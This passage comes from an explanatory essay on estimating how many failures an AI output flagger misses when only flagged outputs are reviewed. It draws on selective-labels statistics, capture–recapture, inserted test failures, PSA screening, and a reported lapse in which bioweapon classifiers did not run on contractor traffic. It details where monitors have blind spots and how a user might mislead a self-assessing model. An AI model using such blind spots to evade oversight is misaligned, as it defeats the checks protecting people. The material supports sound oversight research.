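De-Arteaga and colleagues propose using the experts' own judgement to fill in missing labels. Where experts would almost never select a case, the analyst accepts their prediction as the true label and uses weights for the rest. This may be reasonable when the experts have good grounds for agreeing. If the operator did the same with its flagger, it would label all 990,000 unflagged outputs sound, which assumes that the flagger missed nothing. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues later acknowledge in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021) that agreement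 among experts may reflect shared errors, and that observed data alone cannot rule this out.

### Doubly robust estimators

A more sophisticated method combines the weights with an *outcome model*, a formula fitted to the reviewed outputs that predicts an output's chance of being a failure from its features. If *m*ᵢ is the prediction for output *i*, the *doubly robust* estimate adds up the following over all outputs:

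*m*ᵢ + *L*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ)/πᵢ

The first term is the outcome model's prediction, and the second corrects it using the model's errors on reviewed outputs. When positivity and ignorability hold, the estimate is right in large samples if either the outcome model or the inclusion probabilities are right, which is why the estimator is called doubly robust.

For a flagged output in the shared example, *L*ᵢ and πᵢ both equal 1, so the prediction cancels and leaves the reviewer's verdict *y*ᵢ. For an unflagged output, *L*ᵢ is 0, so the correction is zero (or undefined, if the software divides by the true πᵢ) and only the prediction *m*ᵢ is left. The estimate is therefore 2,000 plus the sum of the model's predictions for the 990,000 unflagged outputs. If those predictions average 0.1%, the estimate is 2,990 failures, and if they average 1%, it is 11,900. The operator knows every inclusion probability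 exactly, but this doesn't protect the estimate from a bad outcome model, as it ordinarily would, because the probability is zero for every unflagged output.

The reviewed outputs can't be used to tell which model is correct. Suppose the failure rate among flagged outputs falls from 60% at the highest scores to 5% just above the threshold. One curve through those points continues down to zero, and another levels off at 1%. Both fit the verdicts equally well, but their estimates of missed failures differ by 9,900.

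Researchers who work on treatment effects have reached the same conclusion. *Extending inferences from a randomized trial to a new target population* (2018) warns that doubly robust estimators rely heavily on the outcome model when positivity fails. According to *Synthesis estimators for positivity violations with a continuous covariate* (2023), extrapolating from the fitted model amounts to being certain that it is true. An ordinary margin of error doesn't account for the chance that this model is wrong, so it narrows as verdicts accumulate, even if the fitted curve is wrong everywhere below the threshold. *Incremental causal effects* (2021) similarly notes that regression estimates avoid the high variance of extreme weights but may have high bias.

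A model's accuracy on reviewed cases is weak evidence of its accuracy on unreviewed ones. De-Arteaga and colleagues showed this with records from a child-maltreatment hotline. They altered the labels so that every case the call workers screened out had no bad outcome. A model trained on the screened-in cases did poorly when the test included cases the workers had confidently screened out. Testing it only on cases with observed outcomes did not reveal the problem.

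### Trimming changes the question

When positivity fails for part of a population, analysts often drop that part and estimate the quantity for the rest, which is called *trimming*. Trimming makes sense when the dropped part was never of interest. Zivich and colleagues give the example of studying how pregnancy affects heart disease among everyone in the United States. Many people cannot become pregnant, and restricting the study to those who can would lose little.

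For the operator, trimming removes 99% of the outputs, including every miss. The only question left is what share of flagged outputs are failures, and the operator already knew that its precision was 20%. Recall in the trimmed population is 100% by construction. Susmann, McClean and Díaz (2025), in *Non-overlap Average Treatment Effect Bounds*, argue that trimming abandons the original object of inquiry. Manski more broadly criticizes researchers who replace an important question with one they can answer precisely, and compares them to the drunk who looks for his key under the lamppost because the light is better there.

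### Bounds that need no assumptions

The alternative is to keep the question and accept a range as the answer. Prevalence is an average of the failure rates among read and unread outputs, weighted by the size of each group. In the example, if *r* is the residual failure rate, it equals

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × *r*

The record gives every quantity except *r*, which must lie between 0 and 1. Prevalence is therefore between 0.2% and 99.2%, and recall, as before, is between 0.2% and 100%. Manski shows that such a range for prevalence is as wide as the share of missing labels, here 99 percentage points. Narrowing it requires further data or assumptions, because every value in the range is consistent with the record.

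Ranges this wide have never been popular. Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, but Manski recounts that Cochran later judged the resulting values too large to be useful. The width is still useful to an operator because it shows that any precise recall figure computed from flagged outputs depends on an assumption.

Worst-case bounds are more helpful when the region without adequate data is small. Susmann and colleagues use ordinary estimates where the data allow it and worst-case values elsewhere, so the width of their range depends on the size of that region. If an operator had a good random sample of all its outputs except the 1,000 from one excluded product, the exclusion would add at most 1,000 failures to the estimate. In the shared example, reviewing flagged outputs alone would guarantee a recall of at least 50% only if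 no more than 2,000 outputs went unread.

Bounds can also be enough to choose between algorithms while the missing labels remain unknown. Liu and colleagues consider a current algorithm that is inefficient whatever the missing labels are. They give conditions under which a single alternative is more accurate for each of two groups, and no less fair, for every possible value of those labels. These conditions require each kind of case to have some positive and some negative labels, and a hard flagging threshold doesn't meet that requirement.

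### What added assumptions buy

There are many intermediate positions between making no assumptions and assuming an exact answer. Manski recommends starting from the widest range and adding assumptions one at a time, because conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them get stronger, a principle he calls the "Law of Decreasing Credibility".

If we assume only that the flagger does no worse than chance, then unflagged outputs fail no more often than flagged ones. In that case *r* is at most 20% and at most 198,000 failures are missed, so recall is at least 1%.

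The operator could also assume a limit on how quickly the failure rate changes with the score. *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations* (2026) takes this approach to treatment effects, using a fitted model only where there are enough data and the assumed limit to bound the effects elsewhere. Suppose the failure rate is 5% at a threshold score of 0.9 and can change by at most one percentage point for every 0.1 of score. The failure rate at a score of zero could then be anywhere from 0 to 14%. If nearly all unflagged outputs score close to zero, there could be about 138,600 misses. The range of possible failure rates is narrow just below the threshold but widens as the score falls, so it is widest for the harmless-looking outputs that make up most of the traffic.

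If the operator instead assumes that the failure rate never rises as the score falls, *r* is at most 5%. But this assumption rules out any large blind spot (a kind of failure that the flagger scores as harmless), so an operator worried about blind spots has little reason to accept it.

Other methods assume a limit on how much labelled and unlabelled cases can differ. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) derives bounds by limiting the difference between labelled and unlabelled cases with the same features. If a score threshold determines which outputs are reviewed and labelled, no labelled output has the same score as an unlabelled one. The operator would therefore have to justify a limit on the difference between outputs with different scores.

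Another approach combines groups that had different chances of review. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records put their patients' survival rates at 40–70%, 20–60% and 50–100%. If the true rate is the same for all three, it must be between 50% and 60%, where the ranges overlap. An operator could similarly route traffic at random between its usual threshold and a lower one. Suppose that, per million outputs, people read 100,000 under the lower threshold and confirm 3,000 failures. Because the routing is random, it is reasonable to assume that prevalence is the same in both groups, and it must then be between 0.3% and 90.3%. The flagger at its usual threshold, with 2,000 confirmed failures per million, therefore has a recall of at most 67%. The lower bound on recall hardly changes, because 90% of outputs still have no chance of review under either threshold.

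In recent work, the method that most narrows the range of possible answers is to have a language model read every case. In *AI-Generated Measurements for Identification and Inference with Missing Data*, Chen, Simchi-Levi and Xiong (2026) study customer ratings, many of which are missing, and have a model assess every conversation, including those without a rating. The assessments need not be accurate, but among customers with the same true rating and the same recorded features, they must be unrelated to whether the customer left a rating. The researchers call an assessment that meets this condition a *weak shadow variable*.

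To apply the method to the example, suppose a second model reads all the outputs and marks 80% of the confirmed failures, 5% of the flagged outputs that reviewers passed, and 5.75% of the unflagged outputs. If it marks failures and sound outputs at the same rates on both sides of the threshold, *r* must be 1%, because 0.80 × 1% + 0.05 × 99% = 5.75%. That gives 9,900 misses and a recall of 17%. But if the failures the flagger misses are also harder for the second model, and it marks only 30% of them, the same 5.75% implies that *r* is 3%, with 29,700 misses and a recall of 6%.

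In tests with real customer-service dialogues and partly simulated data, Chen and colleagues obtained ranges about 89% narrower than those without the model's assessments. Once they knew the true rating, the assessments added little or nothing to predictions of whether a customer would respond, which supports their assumption in that setting. The assumption is harder to justify in AI oversight. Customers have many reasons for leaving a rating or not, whereas the flagger and the second model check much the same text for the same failures, so their errors are likely to be related even among outputs with the same true status. Because observed data cannot test the assumption directly, Chen and colleagues also show how to relax it gradually and measure how much the range widens.

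In the shared example, the assumptions have these effects:

| Added assumption | Misses per million outputs | Prevalence | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 990,000 | 0.2% to 99.2% | 0.2% to 100% |
| Unflagged outputs fail no more often than flagged ones | 0 to 198,000 | 0.2% to 20% | 1% to 100% |
| The failure rate changes slowly with the score | 0 to 138,600 | 0.2% to 14.1% | 1.4% to 100% |
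| The failure rate never rises as the score falls | 0 to 49,500 | 0.2% to 5.2% | 3.9% to 100% |
| Prevalence is the same under a second, lower threshold | 1,000 to 901,000 | 0.3% to 90.3% | 0.2% to 67% |
| A second model's error rates are the same for flagged and unflagged outputs | 9,900 | 1.19% | 17% |

The assumptions in the second, third and fourth rows only set an upper limit on the residual failure rate, so none of them can rule out a perfect flagger. The last two rows do rule it out, because they use new observations of outputs that the usual flagger would pass. Those observations are human verdicts in the case of the lower threshold and machine marks in the case of the second model. Nobody has checked what the machine marks mean below the threshold.

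## Substitutes for a random audit and the assumptions they need

Reading unflagged outputs at random takes staff time, and if failures are rare, reviewers spend nearly all of it on outputs with nothing wrong. Researchers and operators have therefore looked for other ways to judge a flagger or estimate its misses. Each method substitutes an assumption for the missing verdicts, and if that assumption were wrong, some failures would stay hidden.

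### Contraction

Contraction, which Lakkaraju and colleagues propose in *The Selective Labels Problem*, compares a predictive model with bail judges by using the fact that some judges release more defendants than others:

1. Find the judge who releases the largest share of defendants.
2. Rank the defendants whom that judge released by the model's estimate of their risk.
3. Remove the riskiest until the share still released equals the share that a stricter judge releases.
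4. Count how many of the remaining defendants failed to return to court, and compare this with the stricter judge's count, each as a share of the judge's whole caseload.

Suppose Judges A and B each hear 1,000 cases. A releases 900 defendants, 135 of whom fail to return, and B releases 700, 80 of whom fail to return. To match B's leniency, the analyst removes the 200 of A's released defendants whom the model ranks riskiest, leaving 700. If 75 of those 200 failed to return, 60 of the remaining 700 did too, which is 6% of A's caseload against 8% of B's. The model therefore does better than B at the same level of leniency. The court knows what all 700 did, so the analyst never has to guess how a detained defendant would have behaved.

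The comparison is fair only if the court assigns cases to judges as if at random, for instance by rota. If A mostly hears petty cases, few of the remaining 700 defendants will fail to return no matter which model ranked them, and the easy caseload will make the model look better than it is. With random assignment, the method can work even when judges act on impressions that aren't recorded in the case file, because it compares whole caseloads instead of matching individual defendants.

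Contraction provides no information about the 100 defendants whom A detained. An analyst can't use it to evaluate the model at a release rate of 95%, because no judge released that many. Even at 70%, the model gets some help from A's decisions, because contraction counts all 100 as detained. The model might have released some of them if it had chosen its own 700 from the full 1,000. This matters less as the most lenient judge's release rate approaches 100%.

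In AI oversight, outputs get labels by being flagged, so the flagger with the lowest threshold corresponds to the most lenient judge. At the lower threshold from earlier, people read 100,000 outputs per million and confirm 3,000 failures. An operator considering a new flagger could rank those 100,000 outputs by the new flagger's scores, keep the top 10,000 and count the confirmed failures among them. If there are 2,300, the new flagger finds more failures than the current one, which finds 2,000 for the same amount of reading.

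The exercise is easier with software than in court. An operator can work out afterwards what any higher threshold would have done with the same outputs, but nobody can replay a judge's decision under different conditions. D'Amour calls decisions that can be replayed this way "backtestable". The operator therefore needs to run only the lowest threshold, and can run it on a share of the traffic to limit how much reviewers have to read. That share must be random, because lowering the threshold for only one product, or only in quiet weeks, would recreate the problem of the petty cases.

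The other 900,000 outputs stay unread. The new flagger catches 77% of the 3,000 known failures, but its recall across all failures could be far lower, because the calculation excludes failures below the lower threshold. If the new flagger is especially good at catching those, the contraction estimate won't reflect it.

### Randomised trials of two systems

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael et al., 2025) studies trials that randomly assign cases to people deciding alone or with AI advice. D'Amour explains the results with the example of a lender. Nobody can observe how many refused applicants would have repaid in either arm. But random assignment makes the overall share of applicants who would repay the same in both arms, apart from chance, so this unknown share cancels when the analyst subtracts one arm's errors from the other's.

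Suppose officers working alone approve 60% of applicants, and 4% of all applicants get a loan and default. With AI advice they approve 65%, and 5% get a loan and default. The share who get a loan and repay has risen from 56% to 60%, so the share of good borrowers whom the lender wrongly refuses must have fallen by four percentage points, whatever its level. If a wrongful refusal costs ℓ times as much as a default, the change in cost per 100 applicants is 1 − 4ℓ. The advice is worth having if ℓ is above a quarter. In general, the difference in cost between the two arms is

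(1 + ℓ) × (difference in the share who get a loan and default) − ℓ × (difference in the share approved)

Both terms come from ordinary lending records. D'Amour notes that they are closely related to the two quantities Lakkaraju and colleagues had proposed comparing, and that the formula adds a principled way to weigh one against the other.

The same subtraction works for comparing flaggers. Suppose an operator splits its traffic at random between two flaggers, and people confirm 2,000 failures per million outputs under the current one and 2,300 under the new one. The new flagger then misses about 300 fewer failures per million. That would be 30% of the current flagger's misses if it misses 1,000 per million, but only 3% if it misses 9,900, and the trial can't show which is true. The operator can therefore use the trial to choose between the flaggers, but not to judge whether either is good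 enough.

Two further assumptions carry over. First, the outcome must depend on the decision, not on how it was made, so operators need to hide from reviewers which flagger sent each output. Second, one case must not affect another. This assumption could fail if users who discover a gap in one flagger tell other users, whose requests then change in both arms.

An AI system that makes no live decisions is harder to evaluate, because the lender has no outcomes for applicants whom officers refused and the model would approve. When the model is compared with a single group of officers, the range of possible answers has a width of (1 + ℓ) times the share of applicants in that position. D'Amour shows how a trial with two groups of officers narrows the range. Suppose the model would approve 60% of applicants. Among these, strict officers approve repayers who make up 40% of all applicants and defaulters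 who make up 2%. For permissive officers, the figures are 36% and 9%. The strict group alone leaves 18% of all applicants without a known outcome, and the permissive group alone leaves 15%. But the strict group's repayers and the permissive group's defaulters cannot be the same people, so the analyst can count both, which leaves 11%. This improves on the older approach of comparing the model only with the most lenient decision-makers.

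For an operator, the corresponding cases are outputs that a proposed flagger would flag and the current one passes, such as the 4,000 per million in the earlier example. If people read these outputs, the operator would learn which flagger catches more failures, but would still not see the failures that both flaggers pass.

### Extrapolation and reject inference

Lenders need to predict how all applicants would repay, so they have long extrapolated from approved applicants to refused ones. In the simplest form of reject inference, an analyst fits a model to approved loans, uses it to predict whether refused applicants would have defaulted, and adds the predictions to the data as if they were outcomes. This makes the dataset larger but adds no information about refused applicants, because the new labels come from a model fitted only to approved loans. A cautious analyst may raise the predicted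 default rate to allow for whatever led loan officers to refuse these applicants, but has to guess by how much.

A method from the economist James Heckman tries to estimate that adjustment. It uses two equations, one for whether a case gets selected and one for its outcome:

- The lender approves applicant *i* if *X*ᵢβ_T + *u*ᵢ is above zero.
- The applicant's outcome is *X*ᵢβ_Y + *Z*ᵢ.

Here *X*ᵢ is the information in the file, β_T and β_Y are weights to estimate, and *u*ᵢ and *Z*ᵢ stand for everything not in the file. The model assumes that *u*ᵢ and *Z*ᵢ follow a joint normal distribution (a two-dimensional bell curve) and estimates the correlation between them. If applicants who got loans despite poor files repay better than their files suggest, the model treats this as evidence that officers noticed something favourable, and lowers its estimate of repayment for applicants they turned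 down.

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024) note in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* that without further constraints, only the assumed shape of these equations identifies the answer, and only weakly. Reviewers' verdicts are yes-or-no outcomes, which make the model even harder to fit, and it may fail to recover the right values.

Even a successful Heckman correction would not solve the operator's problem in the shared example. It adjusts for unrecorded influences on selection, and there are none when a fixed threshold determines selection. Like the outcome models discussed earlier, it has no verdicts on outputs below the threshold, so it would miss a kind of failure that the flagger scores as harmless and that looks unlike the flagged failures.

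### A known prevalence

An estimate of total failures from some independent source would tell the operator how many are missing. Balachandar and colleagues use such an outside figure in a study of breast cancer. They analysed records of 54,746 women from the UK Biobank, a large health database, all of them aged 45 or under. About 51% had a mammogram in the ten years after joining, and 3% of those got a diagnosis of breast cancer. Doctors rarely test women this young, so the ones they do test may differ from the rest in ways that the records don't show. Published cancer statistics, however, suggested a rate of about 2% for the whole group. If *r* is the rate among untested women, then

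2% = 0.51 × 3% + 0.49 × *r*

which makes *r* about 1%.

Balachandar and colleagues build this constraint into a statistical model that estimates each woman's risk. They add a second, the expertise constraint, which assumes that at least one recorded feature affects a patient's chance of a test only through her risk of disease. Height might be an example, since a doctor has no reason to order a mammogram for a tall woman unless height bears on cancer. They didn't assume this of age or of genetic, racial and socioeconomic features, which plausibly affect who gets tested for other reasons. In experiments on 200 artificial datasets, adding either constraint generally made the estimates narrower and more accurate, but those datasets satisfied the constraints. A false constraint can also make an estimate narrower while moving it away from the truth.

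The expertise constraint is poorly suited to a flagger because it is part of a model that assumes selection becomes more likely as true risk rises. That assumption is reasonable for doctors who understand the disease, but in a flagger's blind spot, risk can rise without affecting the score.

A prevalence figure would be more useful, but AI failures generally have no registries like those for cancer. An operator who borrows the rate from an older model or a different product assumes that the system and its users don't differ in ways that affect it. Small errors in prevalence also change the result a lot. If prevalence is 0.3%, the flagger in the shared example misses 1,000 failures and has a recall of 67%. If that figure is uncertain by 0.1 percentage points either way, the flagger could miss anywhere from 0 to 2,000 failures, and its recall could be anywhere from 100% to 50%. Even with an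 exact figure, the operator would know only how many failures the flagger missed, not what they looked like, so it couldn't improve the flagger from this alone. The most direct way to get a trustworthy prevalence figure is to have people read a random sample.

### Labels from expert agreement

De-Arteaga and colleagues fill in missing labels where experts agree. Organisations usually record only one expert's decision per case, so the researchers have to infer whether others would have agreed. They train a model to predict the experts' decisions and pick out the cases where it is confident. They then calculate how much each expert's past decisions influence each of those predictions. If a prediction depends on the decisions of many experts rather than one or two, they treat it as a consensus and use it as the label. In records from a child-maltreatment hotline, this made a model more precise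 on high-risk cases that call workers recognised but the recorded outcome (whether the authorities removed the child from home) did not capture.

Experts may agree and be wrong, so De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how the inferred consensus treats different demographic groups. This may reveal a shared prejudice but can't prove that there is none. An operator has the more basic problem of finding a consensus to test. A flagger that passes the same kind of output a million times is still only one decision-maker, so its consistency doesn't count as agreement. Human reviewers can agree with each other, but only about outputs they have read. The approach has a limited use where people have already examined a whole class of outputs. If 300,000 of the unflagged outputs consist of an identical error message, a few reviewers can agree that the message contains no weapons instructions, which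 settles all 300,000 and leaves 690,000 unresolved.

Experts can also judge the unlabelled cases directly. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,497 patients who reached hospital alive after a cardiac arrest. For 1,429 of them, doctors had withdrawn life support or some other event had intervened, so nobody could observe whether they would have recovered with continued treatment. Three to five experts reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance of recovery on a seven-step scale. Models that were about equally good at ranking the patients with known outcomes gave substantially different probabilities for the others. When Shen and colleagues trained a model to agree more closely with the experts on the patients with unknown outcomes, it generally became less accurate on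 those with known outcomes.

Their work also shows a risk in training a flagger. Researchers had sometimes labelled every patient with an unobservable outcome as a non-recovery, and models trained on those labels largely learned when doctors tend to withdraw treatment. Similarly, an operator who labels every unflagged output as sound will train the next flagger to imitate the current one.

The experts in this study could only guess. An operator that paid people to read unlabelled outputs would get actual verdicts, so it doesn't need a method that treats human judgement as a proxy.

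### Inserted failures

An operator can plant known failures in the traffic to test a whole pipeline, and the results also give an estimate of how many real failures the flagger misses. Suppose an operator inserts 100 failures into a week's outputs and the flagger catches 80. If it catches real failures at the same rate, the 2,000 confirmed failures are 80% of the total, so there are 2,500 failures and 500 misses. With only 100 insertions, the exact 95% confidence interval for recall runs from 71% to 87%, which puts the number of misses between about 290 and 820. Anthropic's test of its second-stage filter used five insertions.

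Inserted failures have to resemble real ones, but whoever writes them can include only the kinds of failure they have thought of. If the week's traffic contains 2,500 failures of familiar kinds, of which the flagger catches 80%, and 9,400 of a kind that the test's writer hasn't thought of and the flagger never catches, the insertion test will estimate recall at 80% when it is actually 17%. Adding more inserted failures of the familiar kinds would only narrow the confidence interval around 80%.

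An operator also needs to keep the test material out of the flagger's training data, or the test will measure memorization. If the test covers the reviewers too, they must not know which outputs were inserted.

Inserted failures are much more dependable for checking whether a flagger is running at all. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's August disclosures, recommends regularly sending known violations through each filter and treating the filter as broken if one gets past. These failures don't need to be realistic, and blatant ones are better because a working flagger should never miss them. The operator needs to send one by every route that real traffic takes, since a flagger may be running on one product and switched off on another.

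### Two detectors and capture–recapture

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and later making a second catch. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates the share of the population caught the first time. An operator can estimate the number of failures in the same way with two detectors, provided people confirm what each one flags.

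Suppose the flagger finds 2,000 failures, a second detector running on the same traffic finds 1,500, and 1,200 appear on both lists:

| | Second detector flags it | Second detector passes it |
|---|---|---|
| **Flagger flags it** | 1,200 | 800 |
| **Flagger passes it** | 300 | Unknown |

The flagger caught 1,200 of the second detector's 1,500 failures, or 80%. If those 1,500 are typical of all failures, the flagger's recall is 80%, and the 2,000 failures it caught imply a total of 2,000 / 0.8 = 2,500. The usual formula multiplies the two detectors' counts and divides by the overlap, which gives the same total, 2,000 × 1,500 / 1,200 = 2,500. Together the detectors found 2,300 different failures, so both missed an estimated 200.

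People confirmed 300 failures that the flagger had passed, so we need no assumption to conclude that it missed at least 300 and that its recall is at most 2,000 out of 2,300, or 87%. The estimate of 200 for the empty cell depends on the assumption that the two detectors are independent, meaning that the second detector is as likely to catch a failure the flagger missed as one the flagger caught.

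An *odds ratio* measures how far the two detectors depart from independence. It is the odds that the second detector catches a failure the flagger caught, divided by the odds that it catches one the flagger missed. If the ratio is θ, then θ × 800 × 300 / 1,200, or 200θ, failures escape both detectors.

| Odds ratio θ | Failures that escape both | Total failures | Flagger's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
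| 0.5 | 100 | 2,400 | 83% |
| 1 (independent) | 200 | 2,500 | 80% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 3,300 | 61% |
| 48 | 9,600 | 11,900 | 17% |

The three observed counts are the same in every row, so they can't be used to determine which value of θ is right. An ordinary situation can produce even a ratio of 48. One example is the same traffic as before, with 2,500 familiar failures and 9,400 of a kind that nobody has noticed. If the flagger catches 80% of the familiar failures, the second detector independently catches 60% of them, and both miss all the rest, their counts are exactly 2,000 and 1,500 with an overlap of 1,200, as observed.

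If two detectors share a weakness, the formula therefore underestimates the total, which is the usual risk when both are language models reading the same text. If an operator instead trains the second detector on what the first tends to miss, the overlap shrinks and the formula overestimates the total. A third detector would help show whether particular pairs are related, but not whether all three miss the same failures.

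Anthropic now has a second detector of this sort for customers' conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that adds a short instruction after each of Claude's responses, asking the model to assess whether the conversation is potentially harmful and how urgently a person should review it. With Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier labeled potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%. The 78% and 94% measure agreement between two automated systems. They estimate recall only if the conversations the classifier flagged were in fact harmful and typical of all harmful conversations. Conversations that both systems label harmless don't affect either figure.

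Zhang and colleagues also report that since June, self-assessment has revealed large-scale misuse that other methods had not identified. This is good evidence that a second detector can find real misses, and it holds no matter how closely the two detectors' errors are related. But the model is assessing a conversation it has just taken part in. If a user has misled it into treating a dangerous request as innocent, it may repeat the mistake in its assessment.

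### The contractor traffic

An incident disclosed in Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows how much a second detector can establish when the first has failed completely. The company pays outside contractors to converse with its models and give feedback. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on this traffic from May 2025 until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. The setting that disabled the classifiers also disabled the logging of flags, so the review record for those eleven months was empty. It would also have been empty if the classifiers had been running and nobody had asked for anything dangerous. Inserting a single request for weapons instructions could have distinguished these two situations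 in the first week.

The raw transcripts survived, so Anthropic could search them afterwards. It had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, look for harmful biological content in everything the human participants had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, which break down as follows:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same platforms | 757 | None reported |
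| Deliberate red-teaming (authorised attempts to elicit harmful answers) | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | All 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful could have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

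This evidence is firm for the 62 transcripts, since people read every one, but weaker for red-teaming. Only 30 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts were read, and although all 30 were clean, as many as 34 of the 378 could be concerning at 95% confidence. The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted a malicious person could probably have got a job with one of its vendors before April 2026, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's requests would therefore have attracted the least suspicion in red-teaming. Reading more transcripts might not have helped much, because an honest red-teamer and a malicious one may type the same words.

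The larger gap is in the transcripts that Sonnet 5 did not flag. Neither The Next Web nor *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* mentions anyone reading a sample of them, though neither rules it out. If nobody did, the conclusion about nearly all of the 133 million exchanges depends on the recall of one model with one prompt. The scan covered what people wrote, so it could have missed a conversation where harmless-looking questions drew out a dangerous answer.

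Anthropic could estimate that recall from material it already has. The red-teaming transcripts are in effect inserted failures, because the red-teamers were trying to elicit harmful content. Anthropic could count all the red-teaming conversations about biological weapons on these platforms and calculate what share of them the 378 represent. It could also run the blocking classifiers over the stored transcripts to get a second list, which would make capture–recapture possible. Both estimates would have the weaknesses already described.

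Having experts read a random sample of the unflagged exchanges would have tested the scan without relying on any model's judgement. If Sonnet 5 had missed a common problem, say one found in 1 of every 200 exchanges, a sample of 3,000 would have contained about 15 examples, and staff could have corrected the prompt and rerun the scan. Finding no troubling exchanges in the sample would have shown with 95% confidence that they made up fewer than about 1 in 1,000. But that would still allow as many as 133,000 among 133 million exchanges, and for biological weapons a single successful request could matter. No random sample of practical size could have ruled that out, so Anthropic needed a targeted search of all the traffic in any case.

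## What other fields found by checking cases their screens had passed

Doctors seldom biopsy a man with a normal blood test, and lawyers seldom read an email that no search term matched. Some have done so to find out how much a screen was missing. Among the cases the screens had passed, the share that should have been caught ranged from about one in seven in a cancer trial to about one in 1,200 in a lawsuit.

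### Biopsies after normal PSA tests

The Prostate Cancer Prevention Trial ran from 1993 to 2003 and enrolled 18,882 healthy American men aged 55 or older to test whether the drug finasteride prevents prostate cancer. Data from the 9,459 men who took a placebo also made it possible to test PSA screening. They had a PSA test and a rectal examination every year, and doctors recommended a biopsy if PSA rose above 4.0 ng/ml or the examination was abnormal. After seven years, doctors offered a biopsy to every man who still had no cancer diagnosis, whatever his earlier results.

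Results published in 2004 cover 2,950 men who had this final biopsy and had never had a high PSA or an abnormal examination. Of these men, 449 (15.2%) had cancer, and 67 of the cancers were high-grade, the more aggressive kind. The cancer rate fell from 26.9% among men with a PSA between 3.1 and 4.0 to 6.6% among those at 0.5 or below, which biopsies of men above the cutoff could not have shown.

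Of 3,568 eligible men, 618 did not have the final biopsy they were offered, and they may have differed from the men who did. The cancer rate among all eligible men was 12.6% if none of the 618 had cancer and 29.9% if all of them did, so cancer was common among men with normal tests in either case. The trial lost more men in other ways. *Finasteride Concentrations and Prostate Cancer Risk* reports that only 63% of the placebo group ended with either a cancer diagnosis or a final biopsy, though the trial's designers had expected about 60%.

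*Operating characteristics of prostate-specific antigen* (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2005) used the placebo group to work out what different PSA cutoffs would have caught. The analysis included 5,587 men who had had at least one biopsy, 1,225 of whom had cancer.

| PSA cutoff (ng/ml) | Cancers at or above it (recall) | Men without cancer below it (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 83.4% | 38.9% |
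| 2.1 | 52.6% | 72.5% |
| 3.1 | 32.2% | 86.7% |
| 4.1 | 20.5% | 93.8% |

The usual PSA cutoff missed about four cancers in five. PSA was better at picking out the most aggressive tumours, with an *AUC* of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for cancer of any kind. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen man with the disease has a higher PSA than a randomly chosen man without it, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

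Punglia and colleagues reached a similar figure for recall in 2003 by statistically correcting for verification bias in data on men who had been offered biopsies at both normal and raised PSA levels. According to *PCA3 Testing for the Diagnosis and Management of Prostate Cancer* (Bradley, Palomaki and Gutman, 2013), the correction for men under 60 lowered estimated recall at a PSA cutoff of 4.1 from about 43% to 18%. It also lowered the false-alarm rate from 22% to 2% and raised the AUC from 0.69 to 0.86. PSA ranked men better than the uncorrected data had suggested, but the cutoff caught a much smaller share of the cancers.

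The higher AUC is less certain than the lower recall. Bradley and colleagues suspect that part of the change came from how Punglia's team modelled who had a biopsy. They also cite a later study, in which 64% of the men had biopsies, where correction only changed the AUC from 0.682 to 0.678. The recall figure is close to the 20.5% from the prevention trial, although the two groups of men differed in age.

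In response to these findings, some doctors advocated lowering the biopsy threshold to 2.5, according to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*. In an editorial on the 2003 study, quoted by CAP Today, Schröder and Kranse objected that a lower threshold would increase overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm. The biopsies had measured how many cancers the test missed, but not how many of them needed treatment.

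The trial also led to an alternative to a single cutoff, a model that estimates a man's individual risk from several factors, including the result of any previous biopsy (Ankerst, Chi and colleagues, 2006, *Assessing prostate cancer risk*). More recently, some screening trials have put an MRI scan between the PSA test and the biopsy, according to *Overview of Performance Indicators of Prostate Cancer Screening Trials*. This spares many men a biopsy but adds another stage that can miss a cancer. In a Swedish trial, Göteborg-2, one group of men had biopsies after a positive PSA test whatever the scan showed, so researchers can count the cancers that the scan would have missed.

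A more recent study shows how little researchers can learn when almost nobody with a negative result gets checked. Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues (2022), in *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures*, analysed data from 403 men who had a PSA test, an MRI scan and an ultrasound in 2018 and 2019. All three tests were negative for 221 men, and only one of them had a biopsy, because a computer reading of his scan had picked out a lesion. Correcting for verification bias hardly changed the tests' estimated recall, but this is little reassurance because the correction relied on a single biopsy from that group. Day and colleagues pass on the recommendation that future studies biopsy a random share of the men who test negative.

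### Heart attacks among patients whom nobody tested

Records of later events, kept for other reasons, sometimes reveal a screen's misses without a random sample. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, the study of heart disease and electrocardiograms (ECGs) mentioned earlier, uses such a record to test three models that predict from an ECG who will need a blocked artery reopened or bypassed. The models learned from patients who had undergone cardiac catheterization, in which doctors thread a tube to the heart to examine its arteries.

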